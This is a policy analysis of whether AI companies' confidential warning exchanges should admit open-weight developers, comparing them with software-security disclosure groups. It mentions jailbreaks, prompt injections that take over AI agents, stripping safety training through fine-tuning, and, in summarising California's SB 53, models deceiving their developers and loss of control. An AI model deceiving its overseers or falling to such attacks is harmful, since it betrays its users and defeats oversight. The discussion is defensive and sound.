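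Mistral Large 4 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because companies need a commercial licence to offer it as a service. If so, Mistral has to give companies that build on the model some documentation, which could help them understand its known weaknesses. This is the closest the Act comes to passing information from one company to another. But the documentation is for people adopting the model, and the Act creates no system for warning competitors.

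The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with these duties. Mistral signed it, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Open-weight developers therefore don't all take the same position, since Mistral accepted reporting commitments that Meta, a member of the Forum, turned down.

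The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It also asks signatories to tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents to them, which could help Mistral learn more about its own models. Most people who modify a model have no such duties, because the European Commission generally treats them as developers only if they use at least a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission also does not treat a repository as the developer of a model that someone else uploads, so Hugging Face has no duty to report incidents involving the models it hosts.

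SB 53 covers, among other things, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in ways that make catastrophe materially more likely. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. California's emergency office can pass reports to other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. Other developers may learn something from the summary, but it comes far too late to serve as a warning.

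New York amended the RAISE Act to resemble California's law, with a shorter deadline. None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to tell other developers about it. Most of them also require reports about incidents that have already caused harm, while the most useful warnings are often about a jailbreak or test result that hasn't hurt anyone yet. The Frontier Model Forum told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it isn't involved in mandatory incident reporting, so its exchange doesn't connect the two systems either.

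### When telling more people helps attackers

Suppose a company discovers that a little extra training turns a popular open-weight model into a much better tool for attacking power stations. Thousands of people already have copies, so a corrected version won't help. If the company tells 50 others, most of them could do nothing about it, and any of them could leak the method to an attacker, who could use it immediately.

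This objection seems right for dangerous abilities in weights that are already public. The developer has reason to know about them so that it can avoid the same problem in its next model, and Hugging Face might slow new downloads if few copies exist. Other open-weight developers need to know only if they are about to release something similar, and even then a description of what to test may be enough.

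A jailbreak is a less obvious case. Someone who can strip the safety training from their own copy of a Mistral model doesn't need a jailbreak, so attackers would mainly want it for the closed models it also works on. If Mistral leaked it, OpenAI's or Anthropic's users would probably be harmed more than Mistral's. Companies with closed models therefore have good reason to block the jailbreak on their own servers before telling Mistral, but little reason to withhold it afterwards. Mistral and the inference providers could then add filters to the services they run.

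The objection is weaker still for prompt injections, where the company that runs the agent wants protection. Even if nobody can correct the model, that company can stop the agent from making payments without a person's approval, or keep the agent away from untrusted web pages. It doesn't need the exact text of the attack to take these precautions, so a warning can leave out that text, which is the most dangerous part, and still be useful.

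Flaws in shared software need to be kept secret only until the maintainers have a patch, and not telling the maintainers would prolong the danger. The objection hardly applies to malicious uploads, stolen passwords or the addresses of attackers' servers, which Hugging Face can act on the same day it learns of them. It also doesn't apply to weights that the developer hasn't published yet and can still change or withhold.

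## Does a wider membership weaken trust?

A larger group is more likely to leak a warning, and companies may share less with it. But going from six members to eight adds little risk by itself. The risk depends more on who the new members are, what their governments can make them hand over, and whether they profit from a competitor's trouble.

### How quickly the risk of a leak grows

Suppose each member independently leaks a particular warning with the same probability p. Each member keeps it secret with probability 1 − p, so all n members keep it secret with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

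| Members | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the Forum today) | 0.6% | 5.9% | 26.5% |
| 8 (with Mistral and Hugging Face) | 0.8% | 7.7% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

These numbers are illustrative, because there are no public figures for how often AI companies leak warnings. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking a given warning, admitting Mistral and Hugging Face would raise the total risk of a leak by 1.9 percentage points. Keeping them out would then be better only if a leak did more than about 50 times as much harm as their participation prevented. If the two newcomers were careless and each had a 5% chance of leaking, the total risk would be 15% and the threshold would fall to about 11 times.

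The answer therefore depends on the warning. Even a small added risk is too much if Hugging Face could do almost nothing in response, for example because thousands of people already have the weights of a model with a dangerous ability.

The risk of a leak also grows with each warning shared. If the Forum's six members exchanged 20 warnings a year, and each member had a 1% chance of leaking each warning, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 70%. With eight members it would be 80%. But careful selection can make up for size, since a hundred members with a 0.1% chance each would leak less often than twenty with a 1% chance each.

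The formula assumes that members leak independently, which may well be wrong. Several members may have to obey the same disclosure law, or may exchange warnings through the same software, so that one break-in exposes all of them. If leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. But p probably rises with n, because a company in a group of a hundred has less fear of getting caught. The formula also counts companies rather than the people who might leak, and Google may show a warning to more employees than Mistral would.

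A leak can also come from the organisation that runs the exchange. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a hacker who intercepted documents from CERT, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws. The hacker posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list, a leak that a smaller membership would not have prevented.

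### What happened at Microsoft

Evidence about leaks comes from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft tells security companies in the program about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes, so that the companies can protect their customers in time.

In March 2012, a few days after patching a flaw, Microsoft announced that code for exploiting it was public. Softpedia's *Microsoft Blames MAPP Partner for Data Leak, Plans Better Control of Information* reported that the code appeared to match information Microsoft had given MAPP members. The researcher who found the flaw had passed his work to the Zero Day Initiative, which handles such reports and denied leaking it. SecurityWeek reported that the public code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which pointed to Microsoft or one of its partners. In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) named the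 partner as Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese company that had broken its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft expelled the company and tightened its controls, but did not describe the changes in detail.

Further suspicions arose in 2021, after attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Microsoft focused on at least two Chinese members, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025).

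The 2025 case involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said MAPP members received notices about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft dated the first attacks to 7 July. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025) reported that Childs thought someone in MAPP had most likely used the information to build the attack. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by 25 July Microsoft was investigating a possible leak.

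The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that a member leaked, because the attackers could have found the flaw themselves. Windows Central inferred from Microsoft's later restrictions that the inquiry had found leaks. Microsoft hadn't published any such finding, and SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* noted that there were no further details of the investigation. The 2025 leak is a plausible suspicion, unlike the 2012 leak, which is established.

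Even so, Microsoft changed its rules in July 2025 to limit access for members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", including China, according to a spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme at the time. Affected members would now receive a more general description of each flaw instead of sample attack code.

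Microsoft now divides MAPP into four tiers. Members with a legal duty to disclose flaws get general information six hours before the fixes come out, though in August 2025 the spokesperson had said they would get it at the same time as the fixes. Members without such a duty can get 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones that share their own threat data get five days. Microsoft invites a small group to help test the guidance before the others see it.

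Microsoft kept the programme going for 13 years after a proven leak, and after the second serious suspicion it restricted some members' access instead of closing the programme. It judged members by their legal duties and conduct. With Chinese members, conduct is a concern as well as legal duties. Experts cited in *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025) say that Chinese security companies are unusually willing to go beyond defending clients and take part in offensive hacking, which MAPP's rules forbid.

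The disclosure rule would matter for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which make some of the most widely used open-weight models. If they joined a warning community, the other members would have to assume that the Chinese government might learn of some software flaws early. It is less clear whether the rule would also cover jailbreaks.

Mistral is in a different position. The EU requires it to report serious incidents involving its own advanced models, but Google and OpenAI have the same duty. That duty is also much narrower than one to hand over whatever a competitor has said in confidence.

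### Why companies hold back

MAPP gives little evidence about whether competitors will be frank with each other, because Microsoft sends most of the warnings and the members mainly receive them. In the Forum's exchange, each member decides what to tell its competitors. A member that already benefits from the others' warnings may see no reason to send its own.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses this problem with a model of two companies. Each company decides how much to spend on security and can share some of the knowledge it gains with the other. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the partner protects a company as much as a dollar of its own spending does.

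Suppose two companies would each spend $100 on protection on their own, and a binding agreement makes each share half of its knowledge. Each then spends about $67 and receives knowledge worth about $33 from the other, so both are as well protected as before for a third less money.

Suppose one company stops sharing. Its partner gets nothing and goes back to spending $100. The silent company still receives half of the partner's knowledge, worth $50, so it needs to spend only $50, about $17 less than when it shared. The partner has the same incentive to stop. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when both companies are free to choose, the only stable outcome is that neither shares.

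They also find that sharing can make a company less secure even while it saves money, because the company may cut its own security spending too far. In one of their examples, the probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. This would be a concern if a developer with a small safety team, which Mistral may have, treated membership as a substitute for its own tests.

Free riding probably gets easier as a group grows, although a model with only two companies can't test this. Members of a group of eight will notice if one of them never sends a warning, but members of a group of a hundred may not. Microsoft addresses this by requiring each MAPP partner to report 10 and 30 days after a monthly release, including on the protections it has built, and it can suspend partners that don't meet its requirements.

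Gordon and colleagues leave competition for customers out of their model, but they point out that if one company gained sales when another suffered a breach, that alone would be a reason not to help. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, which includes competition, a company that reveals its breaches risks "leakage costs", the sales it loses if customers hear about them. They assume that these costs eventually outweigh the benefits of sharing, so companies share some of what they know but never everything.

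These costs are a good reason to prefer a small group. Gal-Or and Ghose mention that NGSS, a software company, stopped working with CERT in 2003, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's reports to third parties, including potential competitors. That was one company's complaint, but an AI company with an embarrassing flaw could easily have the same fear, and each new member is another company that might use the information against it.

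However, Gal-Or and Ghose find that companies with more similar products may share more. Sharing improves security, which can make customers more willing to buy from the whole industry, and it lets both companies cut prices less sharply. If sharing reduced demand for the other company's product, neither would share. Large companies gain more from sharing than small ones, so in this respect Mistral might have less reason to contribute than Google.

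Much of this may not apply to AI, because few people who choose between ChatGPT and Claude can know or care whether their developers exchange jailbreaks. Both pairs of predictions also come from purely theoretical models, with no data from real companies.

### What competitors already share

Close competitors in the Forum cooperate on at least one subject. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to exchange information about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is often much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. AI companies allow some forms of it but object when a competitor does it against their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

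This supports the view that rivalry doesn't prevent sharing when the rivals have a common opponent. The companies' motive is partly commercial. One unnamed source said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies also have a safety argument, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. They hadn't yet shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.

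Distillation is also the subject on which admitting open-weight developers would be most awkward. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it to extract Claude's abilities. Most Chinese models have open weights, so sharing information about distillation helps closed companies protect their sales from cheaper open competitors. If a member shared the signs it uses to detect distillation, another member that wanted to distil its models would learn what to avoid.

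The article doesn't accuse Mistral of this, but Mistral also competes with the companies that would send the warnings. Hugging Face distributes models from companies under suspicion, including Moonshot, which published Kimi K3 there in July 2026. A closed developer might expect Hugging Face to remove a model the developer believed was a copy, and Hugging Face would have commercial and principled reasons to resist.

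Members could leave information about distillation out of what they send to open-weight developers. The Forum may already do something similar, since the article names only three of its six members as sharing this information. A disagreement about distillation gives OpenAI no obvious reason to withhold a warning from Mistral about a prompt injection that puts Mistral's customers at risk.

Competition law already limits the exchange. People familiar with it told the Hindustan Times that the companies weren't sure what they could share about distillation under current antitrust guidance. A regulator would probably worry more about a group of closed developers sharing information about cheaper open competitors than about a group that included some of those competitors. But wider membership wouldn't remove the concern, because a regulator would also object if sharing helped companies keep prices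 high, as it does in Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

### Nvidia and the argument over open models

If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a warning sent to the platform could also reach Nvidia. A warning about a dangerous ability might reveal that OpenAI was about to delay a model. Nvidia would find that information valuable because it invests in OpenAI and Anthropic and tries to predict how many chips its customers will buy.

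The Forum already has members with conflicts of this kind. Amazon and Microsoft, as both developers and cloud providers, could also profit from early news about a competitor. A rule that confined warnings to Hugging Face's security staff would help if the other members trusted Nvidia to respect it. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Nvidia has never had to meet the Forum's membership conditions.

Nvidia has also taken a side in the political debate over open weights. In July 2026, members of its Open Secure AI Alliance and other organisations signed a letter asking American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They argued that openness would improve safety and security in the long run, strengthen competition and extend American technological leadership. OpenAI also signed, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability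 questions*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and said Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But he rejected the letter's claim that open access necessarily makes safeguards easier or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in some cases where attackers have a strong advantage. Developers should test a particular open model rigorously before release to find out whether it raises the risk.

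This dispute could affect how companies use warnings. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a popular open-weight model can help plan attacks on power stations. The discovery would support Amodei's side, so Nvidia might suspect Anthropic of exaggerating it, and Anthropic might suspect Nvidia of playing it down. If either company then cited the warning in public, the other would have a reason to share less next time.

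The same risk exists among the current members, since OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the letter while belonging to the same exchange. The two companies kept working together, planning the Standards Authority with Google by September and signing the Paris Call alongside Mistral and Hugging Face in November. Amodei's preference for testing is also compatible with admitting open-weight developers, because they can learn from a confidential warning what to test before they publish.

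### Does Mistral's safety record count against it?

A company that shares a dangerous finding needs to believe that the recipient will take it seriously. That is harder to believe of Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, published in July, a panel of seven independent experts graded nine AI companies. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

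| Company | Grade | Score | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four Forum members in the index, which is scored out of 4.3, took the top four places (Amazon and Microsoft, also members, weren't included). This supports keeping the membership small, but the evidence is partly circular because the Forum requires members to publish risk guidelines and support outside testing, and companies score higher on the index for doing these things.

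The panel used evidence available by 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Mistral failed in every area except information sharing, where it got a D-. It had published no safety framework, performed poorly on safety benchmarks and didn't answer the Institute's questionnaire. The panel also judged Mistral the most dismissive of the nine about frontier AI risks.

Publishing weights explains little of this result. The index has no indicator for open release itself. The closest one covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is much harder to prevent once users have the weights. The experts could decide how much each indicator mattered, so this one may have lowered some grades for current harms, but it can't explain why Mistral failed on governance or risk assessment. Meta came fourth despite its open-weight releases, and Z.ai and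 Alibaba, which are known for open models, both scored higher than xAI, whose leading models are closed.

The index is a poor guide to whether Mistral can keep information confidential. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information, and says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. It also acknowledges that a company's practices may be better than what it discloses. One indicator covers how companies report serious incidents to governments and peers, but the experts graded information sharing as a whole, and most of that area concerns public documents and policy positions.

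The higher-ranked companies have not always kept their promises either. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

Mistral's record matters most for warnings about dangerous abilities, because it would then have to decide whether to delay a release. A sender could reasonably doubt that a company which plays down such risks would delay one. Its record matters less for warnings about prompt injections, because Mistral has a commercial reason to protect its customers. Mistral has since signed the Paris Call, but publishing a safety framework would be more convincing evidence of change.

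### Is the problem size, rivalry or openness?

Meta is the best available test of whether publishing weights weakens trust. It had published the weights of its Llama models and was already a Forum member when the companies signed their confidentiality agreement in March 2025, so its openness didn't prevent closed developers from reaching an agreement with it.

It is much harder to tell how frank they are with Meta. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish how much is shared or who sent what to whom. Sharing is voluntary, so Anthropic could in principle send Meta very little without breaking the agreement. Meta is also an unusually attractive partner because it has closed models of its own and far more resources than Mistral.

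The planned pilot with non-members could provide better evidence. The Forum could compare the number and type of warnings each member sent before and after an open-weight company joined, to see whether the others had become more cautious about sharing. It would need to allow for changes in the number of flaws they found, and the group is small enough that one unusual month could distort the result.

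Releasing open weights creates one risk even if every member keeps its promises. If a flaw in a Mistral model also affects Claude or ChatGPT, Mistral's corrected weights could reveal the flaw before Anthropic and OpenAI are ready. Mistral would need to either wait for them, which leaves its own users exposed for longer, or start with filters on its servers.

Hugging Face's preference for working in public would also be a problem if the other members expected it to keep a dangerous ability secret permanently.

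The Forum's members already compete with each other at least as directly as any of them competes with Hugging Face. Size would become a serious problem if the Forum admitted a hundred companies, but two more would change little unless they were unusually careless. The evidence for excluding Mistral and Hugging Face altogether is therefore weak, although there is a reasonable case for not sending them everything.

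The case against admitting the large Chinese developers is stronger. Their government may require them to disclose flaws, Anthropic has accused some of them of copying its model, and the US and China treat AI as a strategic contest. But far more people use their open-weight models than Mistral's, so excluding them, even for good reasons, leaves most of those users without the group's warnings.

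## How has software security warned open-source projects in secret?

Open-source projects have exchanged secret warnings for years, in groups that include both volunteers and competing companies. These groups work best when their members can act on a warning and when each warning stays secret for days instead of months. Much of this experience applies to AI models when the people running them want a flaw fixed. It applies poorly to a dangerous ability in published weights, because there may never be a fix that makes the warning safe to publish.

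Open-source software spreads much as open-weight models do. Anyone can copy the code, many organisations redistribute it under their own names, and the original programmers can't make anyone install an update.

### Who gets a warning on linux-distros

Linux is an open-source operating system that people usually get as a "distribution", a version that a company or volunteer project packages and maintains. Distributions share most of their code, so one flaw often affects many of them. Researchers can warn them all at once through a private mailing list called linux-distros. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules and names 20 members, including volunteer projects such as Debian and Arch Linux and the companies Red Hat, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A wider list adds four other systems, including FreeBSD.

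To join, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming known. Hearing a week early wouldn't help a distribution that takes much longer to protect its users noticeably sooner. The applicant's representative also needs an endorsement from an existing member, or from an unconnected person who has been active for years on oss-security, the public mailing list where the secret reports eventually appear. Applicants make their case on that list too.

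A distribution that only rebuilds another's work doesn't normally qualify for early notice, since it has to wait for the original distribution's fix. It can still qualify if it shows convincingly that the notice would let it release fixes sooner.

In 2014, Qlustar, a distribution for computing clusters, asked to join the list. Solar Designer, who runs the list, wrote on oss-security that the request wasn't unreasonable, but he wasn't convinced that membership would significantly benefit Qlustar's users. He turned Qlustar down and admitted Amazon's distribution. Roland (2014), in *Request for linux-distros list membership*, accepted the decision on Qlustar's behalf and called the reasoning fair.

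The same test would sort AI companies by what they can do on their own. Mistral can retrain its models, and an inference provider can add a filter without waiting for the developer. Someone who only publishes compressed copies of Mistral's models has to wait for Mistral to correct the originals. Hugging Face would pass the test for a malicious upload but fail it for most jailbreaks.

Members of linux-distros may use a report only to prepare a fix for their users, and may show it only to colleagues who need it for that work. They can't tell customers or the rest of their company about it, or add the fix to a product early without explaining it. A member that leaks information must urgently tell the list and the reporter, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak.

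Members are also expected to contribute, and Openwall's page lists who has taken on which job. Ubuntu tests proposed patches and checks whether copied code contains the same mistake. Amazon watches for signs of a leak. Oracle makes sure that reporters propose an acceptable publication date. Several backup positions are vacant, and the page doesn't show how well members do their jobs. But a public list makes free riding easier to notice than in a group where members send warnings when they choose.

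The maximum embargo is 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. The reporter must then post enough detail on oss-security for non-members to fix the flaw. An excluded distribution therefore loses some days of preparation but still gets the information.

### How well the list keeps secrets

Openwall has published the timing of all 139 reports that the private lists received from January to October 2026. The median embargo lasted 6.7 days, but some overran badly. The longest, for a report labelled "AI slop" in the subject line of the public post, lasted almost 58 days.

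The dates are rough evidence that 20 organisations can usually keep a secret for a week. Of the 69 reports from January to June, only three reached oss-security more than a day before the date first proposed for them. One was the "AI slop" report, which had first come with a request for 90 days of secrecy. If each of 20 members had independently had a 1% chance of leaking each report, we would expect about 13 reports to have leaked. The dates wouldn't show whether a member had quietly told an attacker, so they don't prove that nobody leaked.

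The other two early endings both involved the kernel, the core of Linux, which has its own security team and rules. Researchers must tell that team about a kernel flaw and wait for its fix before they tell linux-distros. *Multiple vulnerabilities in AppArmor* (March 2026), by the security company Qualys, acknowledged that linux-distros had clearly helped by reviewing and testing patches. But Qualys said it would stop using the list for kernel flaws because the two groups' policies were so different.

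The next dispute concerned Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* reported frustration over its disclosure in late April, when attack code became public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, pointed out that his team had already given the flaw a severity score. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, replied that the team had scored 168 flaws on the same day and that this one, at 7.8 out of 10, didn't stand out. He asked the kernel team to warn linux-distros directly, about a week ahead, when it knew that a flaw would become prominent. An AI company that sent other developers every test result could likewise leave them unable to tell which one was urgent.

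Qualys then tried a compromise. It reported another kernel flaw to the kernel team on 11 May and told linux-distros on 14 May, once the fix was public. About three and a half hours later, a short notice went to the public list. Qualys held back its full account of how to exploit the flaw until 20 May. By then most distributions had updated, and Qualys judged that the approach had "worked reasonably well". This was one of the two kernel cases, and it suggests that an embargo can end early without much harm if the most dangerous details stay private.

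The other, a pair of flaws called Dirty Frag, went worse. Hyunwoo Kim, who found them, sent patches to a public developers' list and told linux-distros on 7 May, proposing a five-day embargo. It ended within four hours, after an outsider published an attack for one of the flaws and while the other still had no fix in the kernel, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) explains that the outsider had noticed the public patch and worked out what it was for. Another researcher had independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim. jefftk argues that AI tools make such coincidences more likely, and he favours very short embargoes. When he showed a security patch to three AI models, all three recognised it at once, but they disagreed when he removed the description. He warns that this was a quick test with one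 run per model and no control group.

Many maintainers have reached a similar conclusion. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat bugs they find with AI as public. A message in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread explains that others will find the same bugs in parallel. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) cites maintainers of DNS servers, which translate web addresses, who seem to agree. Openwall's figures show that reports to the private lists rose from 40 in the first half of 2025 to 69 in the first half of 2026, but not how much of the increase came from AI.

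### Heartbleed and the companies with the right friends

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, open-source software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. Before the flaw became public on 7 April 2014, warnings about it depended largely on personal contacts.

Google had created a patch for the Heartbleed bug by 21 March but told OpenSSL only on 1 April, according to Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. CloudFlare, which delivers web traffic for other companies, said it had patched its servers on 31 March. Its competitor Akamai patched on 4 April, and Facebook also heard early. Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter and Cisco got no early warning, and some of Yahoo's services stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours after the public announcement.

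It isn't fully clear who told whom. Seifried (2014) wrote in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* that CloudFlare credited Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, or Finland's national cybersecurity centre. This is unlikely, because CloudFlare had already patched the flaw by 3 April, when Codenomicon found it, according to bennyboy64's *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*. People close to Silicon Valley's security circles thought that CloudFlare and Facebook had heard from Google engineers they regularly talked to. Google declined to say whom it had told.

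Linux distributions had about 11 hours to notice a vague message from Red Hat, ask for details and prepare a fix. Red Hat wrote to their private list early on 7 April, offering details on request and saying that publication was planned for 9 April. That afternoon the Finnish centre told OpenSSL about Codenomicon's discovery. OpenSSL published within about two hours, apparently because it thought that if two groups had already found the flaw, attackers might know about it too. SUSE and FreeBSD had replied to Red Hat in time, but Ubuntu was among those left without the details.

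Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called Google's conduct unethical. Patrick Gray, an Australian security analyst, thought it was perfectly reasonable for Google to repair its own servers first. Gray seems right about that, but it doesn't justify the choice of who else got advance notice, since Yahoo's users needed protection as much as Facebook's did. Gray also said that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves" and preferred to rely on personal trust. Openwall's record since then casts doubt on his claim about leaks. Relying on personal trust failed during Heartbleed, when large companies with millions of users got no advance notice because they didn't know the right people.

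OpenSSL afterwards made its policy public for the first time. Rich Salz, one of its developers, told Threatpost that Heartbleed had been a wake-up call. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* now says it usually warns recipients two weeks before a release. The recipients include the operating systems on Openwall's lists and some open-source projects derived from OpenSSL, if those projects have many users and share their own warnings in return. OpenSSL may drop recipients that leak the warnings or, over time, add no value.

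Warning people early also takes work. OpenSSL's *Early access to security issues for support customers* (2018) explained that the process could take several days before each release, because patches and advisories kept changing as recipients tested them. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) announced that its management committee had voted to allow early notice for premium support customers. This may help pay for the work, but it also lets companies buy access that others have to qualify for. A small open-weight developer would be at a disadvantage if an AI warning community did the same.

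### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were processor flaws that let a program read memory it shouldn't have been able to access. They especially worried cloud companies, whose customers often share the same machines. Google researchers reported the flaws to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The companies planned to disclose them publicly on 9 January 2018, which meant keeping them secret for seven months.

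Amazon, Microsoft and Google had time to prepare their clouds. Smaller cloud companies, including Scaleway in France and Packet in the United States, learned of the flaws when the news broke. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, also found out then. FreeBSD's developers heard about the flaws only in late December and released their main fixes in March. Intel later told members of Congress that it hadn't informed US cybersecurity officials before the flaws became public, although the Wall Street Journal reported that it had already told some large customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba in China.

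Small cloud companies were not told about the flaw, but it still became public early because fixing it required large changes to the Linux kernel. Developers had to make those changes in public, and outsiders wondered why they were in such a hurry. In late December an AMD engineer argued that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and his explanation revealed much of how the flaw worked. The Register reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies that had kept it secret published their findings the next day.

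Although they were competitors, Scaleway, Packet and other excluded companies then quickly set up a shared chat channel, where their engineers compared patches and passed on what they had learned from suppliers. But they could start only once attackers had the same public information, so their cooperation couldn't replace the months the largest companies had been given to prepare.

Kernel developers later wrote a standing procedure for handling hardware flaws that are not yet public. It named contacts at the companies involved, so the next researcher to find a flaw would not have to work out from scratch whom to tell.

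FIRST, an international association of security response teams, gives similar advice in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). It encourages companies to find out who depends on their products and to build relationships before a crisis. It also advises them to limit exposure while a flaw has no fix, prepare for early publication, and consider an outside coordinator when many parties are involved. The advice is sensible but general, so the sender must still decide whether adding another recipient is worth the risk. Openwall's rules are more useful here because they set specific conditions, such as a record of prompt fixes.

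### Where model weights differ from software

The comparison with software works best when the person running the model would be the victim.

| | Flaw in ordinary software | Flaw that harms a model's users | Dangerous ability in published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Heartbleed | A hidden instruction that takes over an AI agent | Help with attacking power stations |
| Who runs the affected copy | The potential victim | The potential victim | Possibly the attacker |
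| Effect of a correction | Removes the flaw where people install it | Reduces the risk where people install it | Leaves old copies as useful to attackers as before |
| What can end the secrecy | A patch and a public notice | A corrected model or a filter, then a notice | Possibly nothing |

To exploit Heartbleed, attackers needed someone else to be running a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, so each website that installed the patch left them with one fewer target. But an attacker who wants help from an open-weight model can run the old weights themselves, no matter how many other people have switched to a corrected version.

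Meltdown is closer to the problem of open weights in one respect, because Intel couldn't recall the processors it had sold. Software changes could still protect those processors, though they sometimes made them slower, and most owners wanted that protection. Similarly, a company running an AI agent on a flawed open-weight model can't repair the model itself, but it can limit what the agent is allowed to do.

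Secrecy on linux-distros is also temporary. Solar Designer has worried on oss-security that people mistake the list for a permanently private one when it is only "temporarily-private". The kernel's security team does keep its discussions confidential forever, according to an older version of the Linux kernel documentation, but it publishes the fixes, so outsiders still benefit. If an AI warning community discovered a dangerous ability that it could never safely describe, outsiders might get neither a fix nor an explanation. Exclusion would then hurt a developer such as Mistral far more than it hurts a Linux distribution, which catches up within two weeks. A leak would also be more likely the longer members had to keep the secret.

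Openwall's 14-day limit would therefore suit some AI warnings but not others. Two weeks is enough to add a filter against a jailbreak, though perhaps not to retrain and test a large model. Keeping a jailbreak secret for longer may not help much, since other people can use AI to search for the same one. A result from testing an unreleased closed model could stay secret for longer because outsiders can't repeat the test. An open-weight developer might need months to act on that result, for instance by changing the data for its next model.

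One linux-distros rule would work badly in an AI warning community. Members may protect their own infrastructure before a vulnerability is made public only in rare, extreme cases, and only with changes that reveal as little as possible. An AI company that learned of a jailbreak would want to block it on its own servers immediately. The other members should probably allow this, because a filter on a private server reveals less than a public patch, although attackers could still test the service to find out what had changed.

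Before posting to linux-distros, reporters must ask themselves what recipients could reasonably do during the embargo. This question is just as useful for AI. When thousands of people already have the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, most recipients of a warning can't reasonably do anything about it.

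## What forms of membership are possible?

A warning community could admit only frontier laboratories, or it could be one group in which every member receives every warning. It could also send different kinds of warning to different members, or consist of separate groups joined by a liaison. The designs differ mainly in who decides which companies need a particular warning, and whether they decide before or after the warning arrives.

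### A closed circle

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the closest example of a closed group. It works best when everyone who receives a warning has much the same problem as the sender. The Forum argues in its May brief that a narrow agreement lets it bring together the teams that build technical fixes and give them the information they need.

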